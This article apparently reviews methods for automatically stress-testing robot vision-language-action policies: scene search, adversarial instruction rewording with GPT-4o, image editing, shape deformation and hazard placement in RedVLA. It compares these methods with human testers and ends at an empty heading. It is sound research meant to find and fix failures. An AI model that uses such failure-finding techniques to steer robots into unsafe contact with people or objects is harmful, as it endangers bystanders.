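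| VLA | Random sampling | Spread out, no predictor | Sorting algorithm | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| π₀ | 54.0 | 55.5 | 68.8 | 73.7 |

The best-known figure from this study is the fall in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% with random sampling to 34.7% with the sorting algorithm. The policy was the same in both cases, but the search gave it harder scenes. In a run of 200 scenes, the search would find about 131 failures, compared with about 71 for random sampling. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the robot would succeed in a kitchen, where nobody arranges the objects to make it fail.

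The table supports the claim that failures cluster. Spreading the tests out without a predictor raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 points. For the three VLAs other than OpenVLA, the best algorithm with a predictor added another 18 to 29 points. The predictor's only inputs were the object's type, position and orientation, so the failures must follow some pattern in those inputs.

The claim that failures are sparse has less support. On an easy task with random scenes, even the most reliable of the four VLAs failed more than a third of the time. Someone who tried five random scenes with GR00T-N1.6 would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, and Kanwal and colleagues say that testing it does not require a complex method. A person would have noticed at once that the policies in these experiments were unreliable, so the search was more useful for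 finding where they were unreliable.

Even there the gain is modest. The sorting algorithm found 83% more GR00T-N1.6 failures than random sampling did, but a measure of how widely the failed rollouts ranged rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. The share of the seven objects with at least one failure fell from 95.7% to 84.8%. So many of the extra failures probably repeated weaknesses that random sampling had already found. The weighted score found slightly fewer failures but kept the share of objects at 97.1%, and Kanwal and colleagues consider it the most consistent of their methods overall.

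They did not include a human tester. Random sampling is a poor substitute for one, because a person would choose scenes deliberately, perhaps laying the spoon flat at the far edge of the table, where it looks hard to grasp.

### Keeping the failures different from one another

A program that only maximises failures tends to keep finding the same few kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues designed Q-DEG to avoid this by using quality diversity, a technique that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. In Q-DEG, a solution is a simulated environment in which a VLA often fails.

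The program can change 25 numbers. Six set the position and angle of the camera, three the position of the light, three the background colour of the table and three the colour of reflections. The other ten set the positions of the objects. The instruction stays the same.

In each round, an optimiser called CMA-ES draws eight environments from a distribution of possible settings and, once they are scored, shifts the distribution towards the ones that scored well. A repair program checks that the instruction still makes sense in each environment. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate but the two are far apart, the program moves them together, changing as little as it can. The VLA then attempts the task four times in each environment, which gives a failure rate.

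To check whether an environment is new, the program records the activity in the VLA's last layer before the motion output, at the start of the rollout. It compresses that activity into two numbers, which pick out one cell in a 100-by-100 grid. The filled cells form the archive. Two environments in the same cell produce similar activity at the start of the rollout, even if a person would call them quite different. The compression is rough, since the two numbers account for only about half of the variation in the full activity.

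The reward depends on what the program has already found in that cell. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and the optimiser receives the failure rate minus the threshold. Whenever the failure rate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference. Suppose the policy fails three times out of four in an environment from an empty cell. The reward is 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.075, so the reward for a second such environment in that cell is 0.675. After four of them, the reward for a fifth would be 0.49. An environment from an empty cell would then bring a higher reward, 0.50, even if the policy failed in it only twice out of four, which steers the optimiser towards other cells.

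Zhao and colleagues ran this search on π₀-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, all of which succeeded at least 96% of the time on the unchanged tasks. With 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 environments, Q-DEG found hundreds in which the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once. Some of these may have qualified by chance. π₀-FAST failed 3.2% of the time on the unchanged tasks, so up to about 100 of 800 unaltered environments would also have qualified. But the environments were much harder than the originals. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of them and ran the policies in them again. In those from Q-DEG, π₀-FAST succeeded 55% of the time, OpenVLA-OFT 47% and π₀.₅ 38%.

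The main baselines were random changes close to the original settings and CMA-ES without the archive. CMA-ES alone found about as many environments as Q-DEG for two of the VLAs, but its environments clustered around a few configurations. For π₀.₅, the most robust of the three, Q-DEG found more environments than either baseline. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the unusual environments in its archive gave it starting points for finding failures that a direct search did not reach. Their comparison did not include a human tester either.

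They also tried drawing every setting evenly from its whole permitted range, which produced no qualifying environments for π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅. The VLAs failed so consistently in these scenes that hardly any had a mixture of successes and failures. Failures were rare near the original tasks and nearly universal far from them, so how common they are depends heavily on how far the engineers let the settings vary.

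Q-DEG gives an environment a score of zero if all four rollouts fail, because Zhao and colleagues want successful rollouts from difficult scenes for retraining the VLA. Retraining raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 38% to 82% in the environments they had set aside from Q-DEG, while its success rate on the original tasks fell from 98.4% to 95.6%. But when the goal is to find weaknesses, this rule discards the most dependable ones. If a policy fails nine times out of ten in some environment, all four rollouts will fail about two times in three, and the environment will score zero. The instruction "Close the toilet", the Pennsylvania testers' clearest finding, never succeeded, so a search with this rule would have discarded it.

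### A boundary in friction and mass

None of the three programs above varied weight or grip. The most detailed map of force edge cases comes from ROBOGATE, whose settings include the object's friction and mass. Kim is the only author of the preprint, which is dated March 2026 but mentions a product release of 14 April, so its text is a later revision.

The first stage of Kim's two-stage search runs 10,000 trials with a Franka arm, varying eight settings: friction, mass, size, shape, position, how far the centre of mass is from the middle, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joints. For each continuous setting, the sampling method divides the range into one slice per trial and uses each slice once, so that no part of the range goes untested. Another 10,000 trials use a different arm with a suction gripper.

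The program then divides the range of each continuous setting into ten bins and finds the bins where the Franka succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. It runs 10,000 more Franka trials in those bins and devotes 30% of them to slippery objects of half a kilogram or more, where success seemed to drop most steeply. Trials far from the boundary between success and failure would add little, because their outcomes are easy to predict. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of the first set of trials and 63.9% of the second. The rate rose because the Franka had failed in most of the original range, so searching near the boundary moved the trials towards success.

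To describe the boundary, Kim fitted a logistic regression to the 20,000 Franka trials, which relates the probability of success $P$ to the friction coefficient $\mu$ and the mass $m$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -1.469 + 3.691\mu - 0.419m - 1.400\mu m.$$

At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero. Solving for the friction gives

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}.$$

With mass in kilograms, the formula gives a friction coefficient of 1.511 / 3.551, or 0.43, for a 0.1 kg object and 1.888 / 2.291, or 0.82, for a 1 kg object. The heavier object needs nearly twice as much friction for an even chance of success. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value in the tests, so the formula predicts that the arm will fail more often than not at any friction level tested.

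Kim's text matches the formula for the lighter object, but for the heavier one it gives a friction coefficient of 0.62, which is the formula's value for an object of about 0.64 kg. An engineer relying on the text would expect a 1 kg object with that coefficient to have a 50% chance of success, but the fitted model puts the chance below 40%.

This boundary is for a scripted controller, which follows motions a programmer wrote, not for a learned policy. It mostly describes when a two-fingered gripper loses its hold. A learned policy might squeeze harder or grasp at a better spot, or it might do worse. Kim tested seven VLAs on a separate set of 68 scenes, and all seven failed every time, while the scripted controller succeeded in all 68. Nobody can draw a boundary for these VLAs without any successes. One of them, a version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded 97.65% of the time on standard tasks in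 another simulator.

Kim attributes the zeros to differences in images, physics and objects between the two simulators, and argues that the scripted controller's perfect score rules out a fault in the test setup. But a scripted controller presumably needs neither the camera images nor the step that converts a VLA's output into joint movements, so it could succeed even if one of them was faulty. Such a fault may have caused SmolVLA's collisions, since Kim suspects that the model's motions were at the wrong scale.

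The friction map also shows a gradual decline in success rather than narrow edge cases. At a friction of 0.6, the model's estimated success rate falls from 65% for a 0.1 kg object to 37% for a 1 kg object. A person with a few weights and some slippery tape could discover that heavy, slippery objects are harder to hold, but could not easily work out how much friction a given weight requires or which suspicions are wrong. For example, a tester who watched a lopsided object fall might well blame its balance, but moving the centre of mass made no detectable difference in the model that Kim fitted to estimate risk from all the settings.

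Kim reports that concentrating trials near the boundary improved this risk model. Given a random failure and a random success, the model assigns the failure the higher risk 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model built on the first stage alone. The baseline is uniform sampling, without a human tester. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the better model also learned from twice as many Franka trials. Kim lists a result for uniform sampling with the full 20,000 trials, but it is the same 75.4% as for the first 10,000, and the figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate.

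### Which classes of failure the programs record

In all of these simulated experiments, a program decided whether each rollout had failed. Three of the methods record only that result, so their failures can be classified only by the settings that the program varied.

| Method | Label that the simulator's program assigns | Failure classes in the output |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMD, Sagar and colleagues | Success or failure | Possible geometric edge cases when sizes change; otherwise sensitivity to colour and light |
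| FATE-VLA, Kanwal and colleagues | Object lifted or not | Geometric failures linked to object, position and orientation |
| Q-DEG, Zhao and colleagues | Task completed or not, over four rollouts | Geometric failures linked to position and viewpoint; sensitivity to colour and light |
| ROBOGATE, Kim | Success, missed grasp, lost grip, collision or timeout | Force and geometric failures, mapped for a scripted controller |

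According to the common claim, automated search finds geometric and force failures, and the table lists some. But many of the changes in RoboMD and Q-DEG are to colour and light, and a failure caused by a red tabletop fits none of the five classes. Human testers find such failures too, as RoboArena's evaluators did in dim rooms.

ROBOGATE's finer labels describe how a trial ended, which is not always why it failed. Among the Franka's failures, 38% were timeouts, 27% lost grips, 20% collisions and 15% missed grasps. Kim explains that on slippery objects the gripper often slips repeatedly until time runs out. The program then records a timeout, and only a comparison with less slippery objects reveals that the cause is a lack of friction.

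The table has no semantic confusions, affordance errors or recovery breakdowns, but this is partly a result of the labels, and such failures may still have occurred. Q-DEG's instructions identify a bowl by its location, and in some failed rollouts the arm may have reached for the wrong one. FATE-VLA would count a failed lift whether the arm tried to lift the spoon in a way that could never work or missed it and carried on with an empty gripper. A simulator can rebuild each of these scenes from its stored settings, so a person could replay the failures and sort them by cause, as Zhang and colleagues did with their recordings.

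## The case that the search space decides what is found

FATE-VLA, Q-DEG and ROBOGATE may have found geometric and force failures only because engineers gave them positions, camera angles and friction coefficients to vary. If so, the difference between what automated search and human testers find comes from their search spaces and success checks, not from any inherent tendency of automated search towards geometry and force or of human testers towards meaning.

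To put this more exactly, let $X$ be the set of conditions that a tester or program can create, $\tau_x$ the rollout under condition $x$, and $g$ the success check, which equals 1 when it flags a failure. Then

$$\text{failures found} \subseteq \{x \in X : g(\tau_x) = 1\}.$$

A failure that needs a condition outside $X$ never occurs during the test, and a failure that $g$ doesn't flag isn't counted. For example, a program that checks only whether the robot lifts a knife records a success even if the robot lifts it by the blade.

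This much is true by definition. The debatable claim is that a person and a program with the same search space and the same check would find the same failures. No experiment described here tests that, so its support comes mostly from how engineers built the methods. But existing studies can test the weaker prediction that a program that changes the wording should find misunderstandings, and one that checks for damage should find dangerous handling.

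### Programs that change the instruction

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues built their search around GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images and text. The program gives GPT-4o a picture of the robot's workspace and a short task label, such as "turn_off_light", and prompts it for instructions that describe the task correctly, resemble what users might say and are hard for the robot. The program requests five lists of instructions and keeps the one whose sentences differ most from one another. The policy then attempts each instruction in simulation, and a rule checks whether it succeeded, for example whether a drawer has closed. The next prompt includes the instructions that led to failure as examples.

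The policies did much worse on the generated instructions. On CALVIN, a simulated set of 27 tabletop tasks, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can from 25 different positions fell from 76% to 31% with instructions that GPT-4o wrote without feedback from earlier failures.

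The instruction "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" never got 3D-Diffuser to open the drawer, and "Find the light source and suppress its glow" worked 9% of the time. Karnik and colleagues read the hardest instructions and identified five habits of phrasing: breaking a task into steps, using rare words, writing as if to a human, adding adverbs and adding unnecessary actions. Since the tasks and starting scenes stayed the same, the wording must have caused most of the extra failures. A program found these failures, although the common claim is that human testers find this kind.

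These results do not compare human testers with automated search. Crowd workers wrote CALVIN's 400 instructions, but they were describing tasks rather than trying to break a policy, and 3D-Diffuser had trained on those instructions.

The program also relies on GPT-4o to keep the instructions accurate. One of the hardest instructions, "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", is listed in the results under the task of pushing something into a drawer, with a success rate of 7%. A robot that followed it exactly would fail that task's check. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from instructions that describe a different task.

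Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, tried to make the instructions more varied and more realistic. Their program, Q-DIG, keeps an archive with one place for each of eight styles of wording. Five styles are the habits that Karnik and colleagues identified. The other three, including slang and wordy phrasing, come from instructions that the team had seen cause failures. In each round, GPT-4o looks at the scene and rewrites a stored instruction in another style, the VLA attempts the task several times, and a language model judges which style the new instruction belongs to. The instruction enters the archive if its place is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. The score is

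$$J = s(1 - s),$$

where $s$ is the VLA's success rate with that instruction. An instruction that works four times out of ten scores 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, while one that never works scores zero. This discourages sentences so strange that they no longer describe the task, but, like Q-DEG's scoring rule, it gives no credit for the most dependable failures.

The table shows how often three VLAs succeeded on ten simulated tasks before any retraining. For the "Rephrased" column, GPT-4o reworded the original instructions without feedback from the robot.

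| VLA | Original instruction | Rephrased | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

For the first two VLAs, the searches found much harder wordings than simple rephrasing did. Rephrasing alone lowered GR00T N1.6's score by 49 points, so a person who tried a few sentences would have noticed its sensitivity to wording.

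Q-DEG is a useful comparison with Q-DIG because much of the same team built it and ran it on two of the same VLAs. Zhao and colleagues varied the scene instead of the instruction and found failures linked to the scene, while Q-DIG found failures linked to wording. The two searches also differ in other ways, including the tasks and the optimiser, but their results are what one would expect if the search space decides what is found.

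Changing the wording doesn't always reveal a language problem. Srikanth and colleagues also tried LIBERO-Spatial, the task set used for Q-DEG, and found that the VLAs solved the tasks from the images alone. Each starting scene had only one task, so the policies could succeed without using the instruction. A search over wording would find few failures there, even though ignoring instructions is a serious semantic weakness. To expose it, the program would also have to change the scene or assign a different task in the same scene.

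The team also tested four generated instructions on a real arm that had to push a Coke can. The project's website, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, gives their exact wording. The original instruction worked in 9 of 10 trials. "Meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" worked in none, and a chatty request to move the "coca cola beverage container" worked in 5. Two lists of steps that kept the words "coke can" worked in 8 and 10 trials, respectively. Four instructions are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that the object's name mattered more than the instruction's length.

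When the "aluminum beverage container" instruction failed, the arm missed the can and pushed nothing. A person classifying the video by its first visible error would probably call that a bad approach, as Zhang, Qi and Zheng did with similar errors in their hardware study. But after the policy was retrained on the same kind of demonstrations with more varied instructions, the same sentence worked in seven of ten trials, even though it had been left out of the training. The original failure came from the language training rather than a lack of suitable motions, so counts based on videos may miss some semantic failures.

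Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people to rank instructions from the three methods by how human they sounded. With 1 as the best rank, Q-DIG averaged 1.67, rephrasing 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming 2.24. On a seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored about one point higher than Embodied Red Teaming but not significantly higher than rephrasing. GPT-4o wrote all the instructions, so the ratings don't show whether people would mistake any of them for human writing.

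### Programs that edit what the robot sees

RoboART, a method by Majumdar and colleagues, predicts a policy's performance from edited photographs. For each change, an image model makes four edited versions of each of 100 photographs of ordinary starting scenes. A vision-language model picks the version that best matches the request or rejects all four. The program then encodes each selected picture with the policy's own network and measures its distance from the most similar ordinary pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the picture counts as an anomaly.

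The engineers set the threshold so that ordinary pictures count as anomalies about as often as the policy normally fails. Their two policies succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so about 35% of ordinary pictures count as anomalies. The predicted success rate after a change is the share of edited pictures that are not anomalies. If 80 of the 100 edited pictures are anomalies, the program predicts a 20% success rate.

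Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm. They tested both policies under twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per change, a measured rate has a standard error of up to 11 points, so some of the disagreement may be noise. The rank correlations between predicted and measured difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7.

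Changing the table's height reduced one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues note that one might have expected the opposite, since the training data included objects in many positions. The program correctly predicted that the height would matter more. This supports the argument that engineers' intuitions are a poor guide to where policies fail, although engineers wrote the list of changes, as they did with RoboMD.

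The method finds sensitivity to light and colour and, in the case of the table, a geometric weakness. It cannot identify a failure as semantic confusion, because it predicts only how often the policy will fail, not whether the arm would reach for the wrong object, crush the right one or stop. It also misses any change that leaves the image the same, such as a heavier object in identical packaging.

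A learned video simulator goes further by predicting what happens after the first image. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* by further training Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on recordings of robots. The simulator generates the next camera images from the current ones and the policy's planned motions. The policy responds to those images with more motions, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. An image editor can add almost any object to the starting scene, so nobody has to build a three-dimensional model of it or program its physics.

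The team compared the simulator's predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. For their strongest policy, the predicted and measured success rates under different kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86, although the predictions were too low overall. Adding soft toys as distractions lowered success the least, putting a coloured cloth behind the objects lowered it more, and asking the robot to handle an unfamiliar object lowered it the most.

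People who watched the generated videos could see that unfamiliar objects caused so much trouble because the policy often went for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it approached a banana. The team found this semantic confusion by changing the scene and the instruction together. The program generated the scene and the video, while people scored the rollouts as successes or failures and recognised the confusion.

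### Programs that check for harm

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of images and requests, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discarded unsuitable ones. Each scene had to contain a hazard, such as a sharp knife, and judging what was safe had to require both the image and the request. The request also had to leave something unclear or involve a person nearby. An unclear request might not specify which bottle to pick up, where to put it down, or that a knife should be held by its handle.

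When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a human hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team saw the same behaviour when they recreated both scenes with real props. They do not report how many scenarios they tried or how many were unsafe, so the examples show that the method can find such behaviour but not how common it is.

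The laptop case fits none of the five failure classes. The robot closed the right object, but it could have broken the screen. A check that measured only the lid's angle would have recorded a success. The team's rules for choosing scenarios also cover objects that the robot has to grasp in a particular place, so the method could find affordance errors too, though neither published example is one.

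Karnik and colleagues tried a simpler safety check, which was whether anything fell off the table. GPT-4o wrote some instructions meant to make objects fall and some harmless ones. Objects fell even after harmless instructions such as "Rotate the blue object 10 degrees clockwise, keeping it in place". The team show two examples of each kind and give no rates.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for unsafe behaviour. It leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one object to a simulated scene to create a hazard. It uses harmless rollouts to find where the gripper travels, closes or shakes back and forth, then puts the object in one of those places. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object a short distance across the table and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest to it when searching for collisions,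 and towards the nearest place where the gripper closed when searching for accidental grasps.

The check can flag a single dangerous event, too many repetitions of an event, or one event following another. On average, the program triggered the intended event in more than 95% of trials for single events, 88.9% for repeated ones and 66.1% for sequences. The averages for the six VLAs ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π₀.₅. The generally more capable policies were easier to lead into danger, perhaps because they follow their usual path more reliably and reach whatever lies on it.

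These percentages don't estimate how dangerous the policies would be in a home, because the team chose an unsafe event for each scene and confirmed with a stand-in VLA that it could happen there. The program then moved the object into the arm's path. The percentages do show that the policies fail to avoid such objects. Yuhao Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most unsafe rollouts, the robot either finished the task or at least interacted with an object it needed. A program that checked only for task completion would have counted some of those rollouts as successes.

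In some scenes, the policies reached for the hazardous object and almost never finished the task. This looks like semantic confusion, although the program never changed the instruction. It might instead be a movement habit, since the program may have put the object where the arm usually closes its gripper. To tell the two apart, somebody could put a harmless object in the same place, or move the hazardous object away and see whether the arm follows it.

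### What these searches cannot reach

All of these programs set the instruction, the starting scene or the first image, then do not intervene during the trial. They find a failure to recover only if the policy first makes a mistake by itself. The Pennsylvania testers, by contrast, could cover a camera halfway through a trial. Automated search could also intervene mid-trial. LIBERO-MAX already moves a target during a simulated rollout, and a search program could choose when and how far to move it.

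The success check is harder to extend. FATE-VLA checks only whether the robot lifted the object, so it cannot flag a dangerous grip. RedVLA's check for sequences could be adapted to detect a common failure to recover, in which the gripper closes on nothing and then opens over the bowl as if it held something. An engineer could write this rule in a few lines, but only after realising that robots fail this way.

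A person watching a robot does not need such a rule. RoboArena's evaluator could object to a policy that kept grabbing at a cup, although nobody had defined that as a failure. One could call this a broader success check, but the claim that the search space decides what is found can be tested only if engineers can give a program the same check and search space. If every advantage people have counts as a broader check or a larger search space, no experiment could show that the searcher matters.

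Some physical failures are also hard to find without a physics simulator or a real robot. The Veo simulator still has difficulty with contact, especially between small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. A video model is therefore poorly suited to finding a slip caused by 50 extra grams. The eight-second limit also rules out most long tasks in which a robot makes a mistake early and has to correct it later.

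### Whether a program can extend its own list

Human testers can think of new changes to try in the middle of a session. When the policy in the Pennsylvania kitchen couldn't find groceries by brand name, the testers tried describing them by colour. Most search programs cannot do this; RoboART, for example, chooses its set of changes once, at the start. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a later version could add changes similar to those that caused trouble, but they did not build one.

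Embodied Red Teaming weakens this argument, because GPT-4o came up with new variations without a list of styles. It produced instructions with adverbs and with phrases such as "towards yourself", and the researchers noticed only afterwards that these features caused failures. Srikanth and colleagues then turned those observations into most of Q-DIG's list of styles.

But a search without a list can also be repetitive. When a language model sorted the instructions into Q-DIG's eight styles, those from Embodied Red Teaming covered 32.5% of the styles on average, or two or three of the eight. Q-DIG covered more than 90%, as expected, since it targets each style in turn. If Embodied Red Teaming had found a ninth style, the sorting would have missed it, because every instruction had to go into one of the eight.

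GPT-4o also got much less information from each trial than a person would. The program gave it the instructions that had failed but not the rollouts. A person who sees the arm reach the handle and stop might next try a drawer that is already slightly open. The failure of "open the drawer" would not by itself suggest that test, and GPT-4o could not have set it up anyway, because in Embodied Red Teaming it can change only the words. The Veo team's method can change both the scene and the request, but as described it generates and filters the scenarios in advance, without using the outcome of one rollout to design the next.

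A current vision-language model could examine each rollout, suggest a cause for any failure, and test that explanation by changing the wording, the objects or the timing of a disturbance. None of the systems described here does all of this. Embodied Red Teaming and Q-DIG both used GPT-4o, so their results are weak evidence of how inventive a 2026 model's tests would be.

Srikanth and colleagues collected material that could have helped answer the question. Before the ranking exercise, they asked each of the 40 participants to write two instructions for each of five tasks, one in their own natural phrasing and one to confuse the robot. That would make about 200 deliberate human attempts to mislead a robot, on the same tasks that the programs had worked on. The team published the ratings of the generated sentences but no robot results for the instructions that participants wrote.

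## What happens when people and search work on the same system

No published study compares a human tester with a search program on the same manipulation policy under equal conditions. In the closest experiment, Goel and colleagues ran their search for failure-inducing object shapes on four policies, once with a person choosing which parts of the object to deform and once with a vision-language model choosing them.

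### How the program deforms an object

The program stores an object as a mesh, a closed surface of small triangles. Before the search starts, a person or a model picks some of the triangles' corners as handle points, which the program will move, and others as anchor points, which stay put. For example, the program can widen a bowl by moving handles around its rim outwards while anchors hold its base in place.

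Moving the handles alone would produce spikes, so the rest of the surface has to follow smoothly. The program gives each triangle a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. It then looks for the corner positions $V$ that fit all of these matrices, $J$, as well as possible while the anchors stay at their positions $T_a$:

$$V^* = \arg\min_V \; \lVert LV - \nabla^{T} A J \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert K_a V - T_a \rVert^2 .$$

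The first term grows when triangles stretch or turn differently from the transformations in their matrices. $L$, $\nabla$ and $A$ are fixed matrices that the program computes from the original mesh. In the second term, $K_a$ selects the anchors and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving them. The handles do not appear in this equation. After solving it, the program measures how far the handles are from their intended positions, adjusts the triangles' matrices slightly to bring the handles closer, and solves the equation again. Because neighbouring triangles share corners, a pull on the rim spreads through the wall of the bowl.

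A search tests ten shapes in each of ten rounds. For each shape, the program shifts a randomly chosen half of the handles by small random amounts. The shapes on which the policy succeeds least often become the starting points for the next round. Changing only half of the handles lets the program refine one part of a promising shape without spoiling the rest. In the grasping experiments, the policy made 64 attempts on each shape, or about 6,400 per object. One search took between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card.

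None of the four policies takes instructions. Contact-GraspNet chooses a grasp from a point cloud, a set of surface positions measured by depth cameras. It had to pick up 22 household objects, one at a time, and keep hold of each while the arm shook it sideways. Two others inserted a plug into a socket, but only one of them used a point cloud. The fourth opened drawers.

### A person's handles and a model's handles

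In the automated version, GPT-4o receives four views of the object with numbered points on the surface, and the points' coordinates. It suggests several sets of handles and describes what each could change. For a bowl, it suggested one set for the width of the rim, one for the side profile and one for the height. In response to a second prompt, it picks the best set, judging first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how useful the change would be for testing a grasping policy. In the manual version, a person picks the handles. Once the handles are chosen, the same search program does everything else in both versions.

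Goel and colleagues measure the damage as the largest relative fall in success,

$$\text{drop} = \max_{\theta} \frac{S_0 - S_\theta}{S_0},$$

where $S_0$ is the success rate on the original object and $S_\theta$ the rate on a deformed version. If the robot lifts the original bottle 80% of the time and the worst version 20% of the time, the drop is 75%. For drawers, $S$ is the average distance that the drawer opens. The last two columns of the table show how much more irregular the surface became in the shapes with the lowest success.

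| Policy | Observes the object's shape | Drop with person's handles | Drop with GPT-4o's handles | Added complexity, person | Added complexity, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Yes | 63.4% | 76.3% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Drawer opening | No | 98.9% | 61.9% | 0.054 | 1.517 |
| Insertion without point cloud | No | 73.95% | 67.4% | 0.096 | 0.286 |
| Insertion with point cloud | Yes | 71.7% | 77.7% | 0.155 | 0.358 |

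Both versions found severe failures in every policy, and neither was consistently better. Goel and colleagues attribute the insertion results to what each policy observes. The policy without a point cloud works from 24 numbers that describe the arm's joints, the gripper and the target, but not the plug's shape. A new shape therefore matters mainly when it changes the physical contact. The person's handles concentrated on features that affect this contact. GPT-4o's handles changed geometry that stands out visually, which did more harm to the policy that observes the plug. For grasping, Goel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o identified important contact regions that people may overlook.

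They don't explain the drawer result this way, but it fits the same pattern. The drawer policy also works from numbers and never observes the shape of the cabinet. So the person's handles did better against both policies that cannot observe shape, and GPT-4o's did better against both that can. With only four comparisons, this could be a coincidence. If each winner were decided by a coin toss, the results would split along this line one time in eight.

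In the drawer task, the person's handles increased surface complexity only slightly but almost stopped the robot from opening the drawers. GPT-4o's handles were much more irregular and did less damage. This is a further advantage of the person's handles, because a robot is more likely to encounter a slightly unusual drawer than a badly distorted one. Goel and colleagues write that the manual handles caused near-complete failure immediately, while their figures show that the search took six rounds on average to halve performance.

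Another experiment in the same study makes the grasping result harder to interpret as a comparison of human and machine judgement. When the program picked handles at random from a list of well-spread surface points, the drop was 68.4%, larger than with the person's handles. When it used every point on the list, the drop was 71.4%. The person may have chosen fewer handles than the random method, which would have given the search less freedom, but Goel and colleagues do not report how many the person chose.

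Goel and colleagues print GPT-4o's prompts in full, but they do not say who chose the manual handles, how many people took part, what they knew about the policies or how much time they had. Someone who had trained the insertion policy would know that it cannot observe the plug and would naturally focus on the contact surfaces, while a tester without that knowledge might choose differently. GPT-4o was also working on unfamiliar material in the insertion task. Goel and colleagues noticed that it chose poorly on parts such as USB connectors, and they let the user take over in such cases.

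The experiment cannot show whether people and programs find different classes of failure, because both versions could only change an object's shape. The person did not watch a rollout and think of a new test, move the socket or interrupt the arm. The experiment does show that where one searches within a single search space can matter a great deal, by 37 percentage points for the drawers. This counts only mildly against the strongest form of the view that the search space decides what is found, because nobody checked whether the two versions had exposed the same weaknesses.

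It is also uncertain how many of these failures are edge cases. Goel and colleagues repeated the searches with a limit on how far the handles could move on average. With GPT-4o's handles, grasping success still fell by 58.3%, while complexity rose by only 0.002. Small changes in shape can therefore cause large drops in success, but the searches did not measure how wide the range of harmful shapes is.

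### The printed shapes

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on real arms. A plug-inserting policy that succeeded 90% of the time with the original plug succeeded 22.5% of the time with one deformed plug and 55% with another, in 40 trials each. In simulation, the success rates for these two had been 25% and 45%. Contact-GraspNet's success rate fell from 80% to 30% with a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a screwdriver, in 20 trials for each shape.

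These large differences show that at least some of the failures are not artefacts of the simulator. The insertion result is particularly convincing because the simulated arm was a Franka and the real one was an xArm 6. But the team printed only four deformed shapes and does not say whether a person's handles or GPT-4o's produced them, so the trials do not show how the two compare on hardware.

Goel and colleagues also published videos of the trials. The deformed plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket, the bottle slipped out, and the gripper grasped the screwdriver in a bad position. Someone who saw only the first two videos might reasonably record a weak grip. The search had changed only the objects' shapes, so the team knew the problem started there, but they say that explaining a failure still requires manual analysis.

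In Goel's manual version, a person says where to look and a program finds the failure, but a person can also supply the remedy for failures that a program has found. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) use a program to collect the grasps a policy keeps failing. A person in virtual reality then picks up each object with their own hands, and the system adds the two points where they held it to the policy's training. The policy succeeded on 83% of unseen objects in simulation, compared with 55% for Contact-GraspNet, but Unni Krishnan and colleagues attribute that gain to reinforcement learning, so it does not measure what the person added.

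People may also have less to do in the shape search. In *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness*, Goel (2026) trained a generator on the results of earlier searches. The generator proposes harmful deformations in seconds instead of hours. In simulation, it succeeded for more than 80% of objects that were not in its training data. It probably misses any kinds of harmful deformation that the earlier searches missed.

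### An algorithm that chooses trials on a real arm

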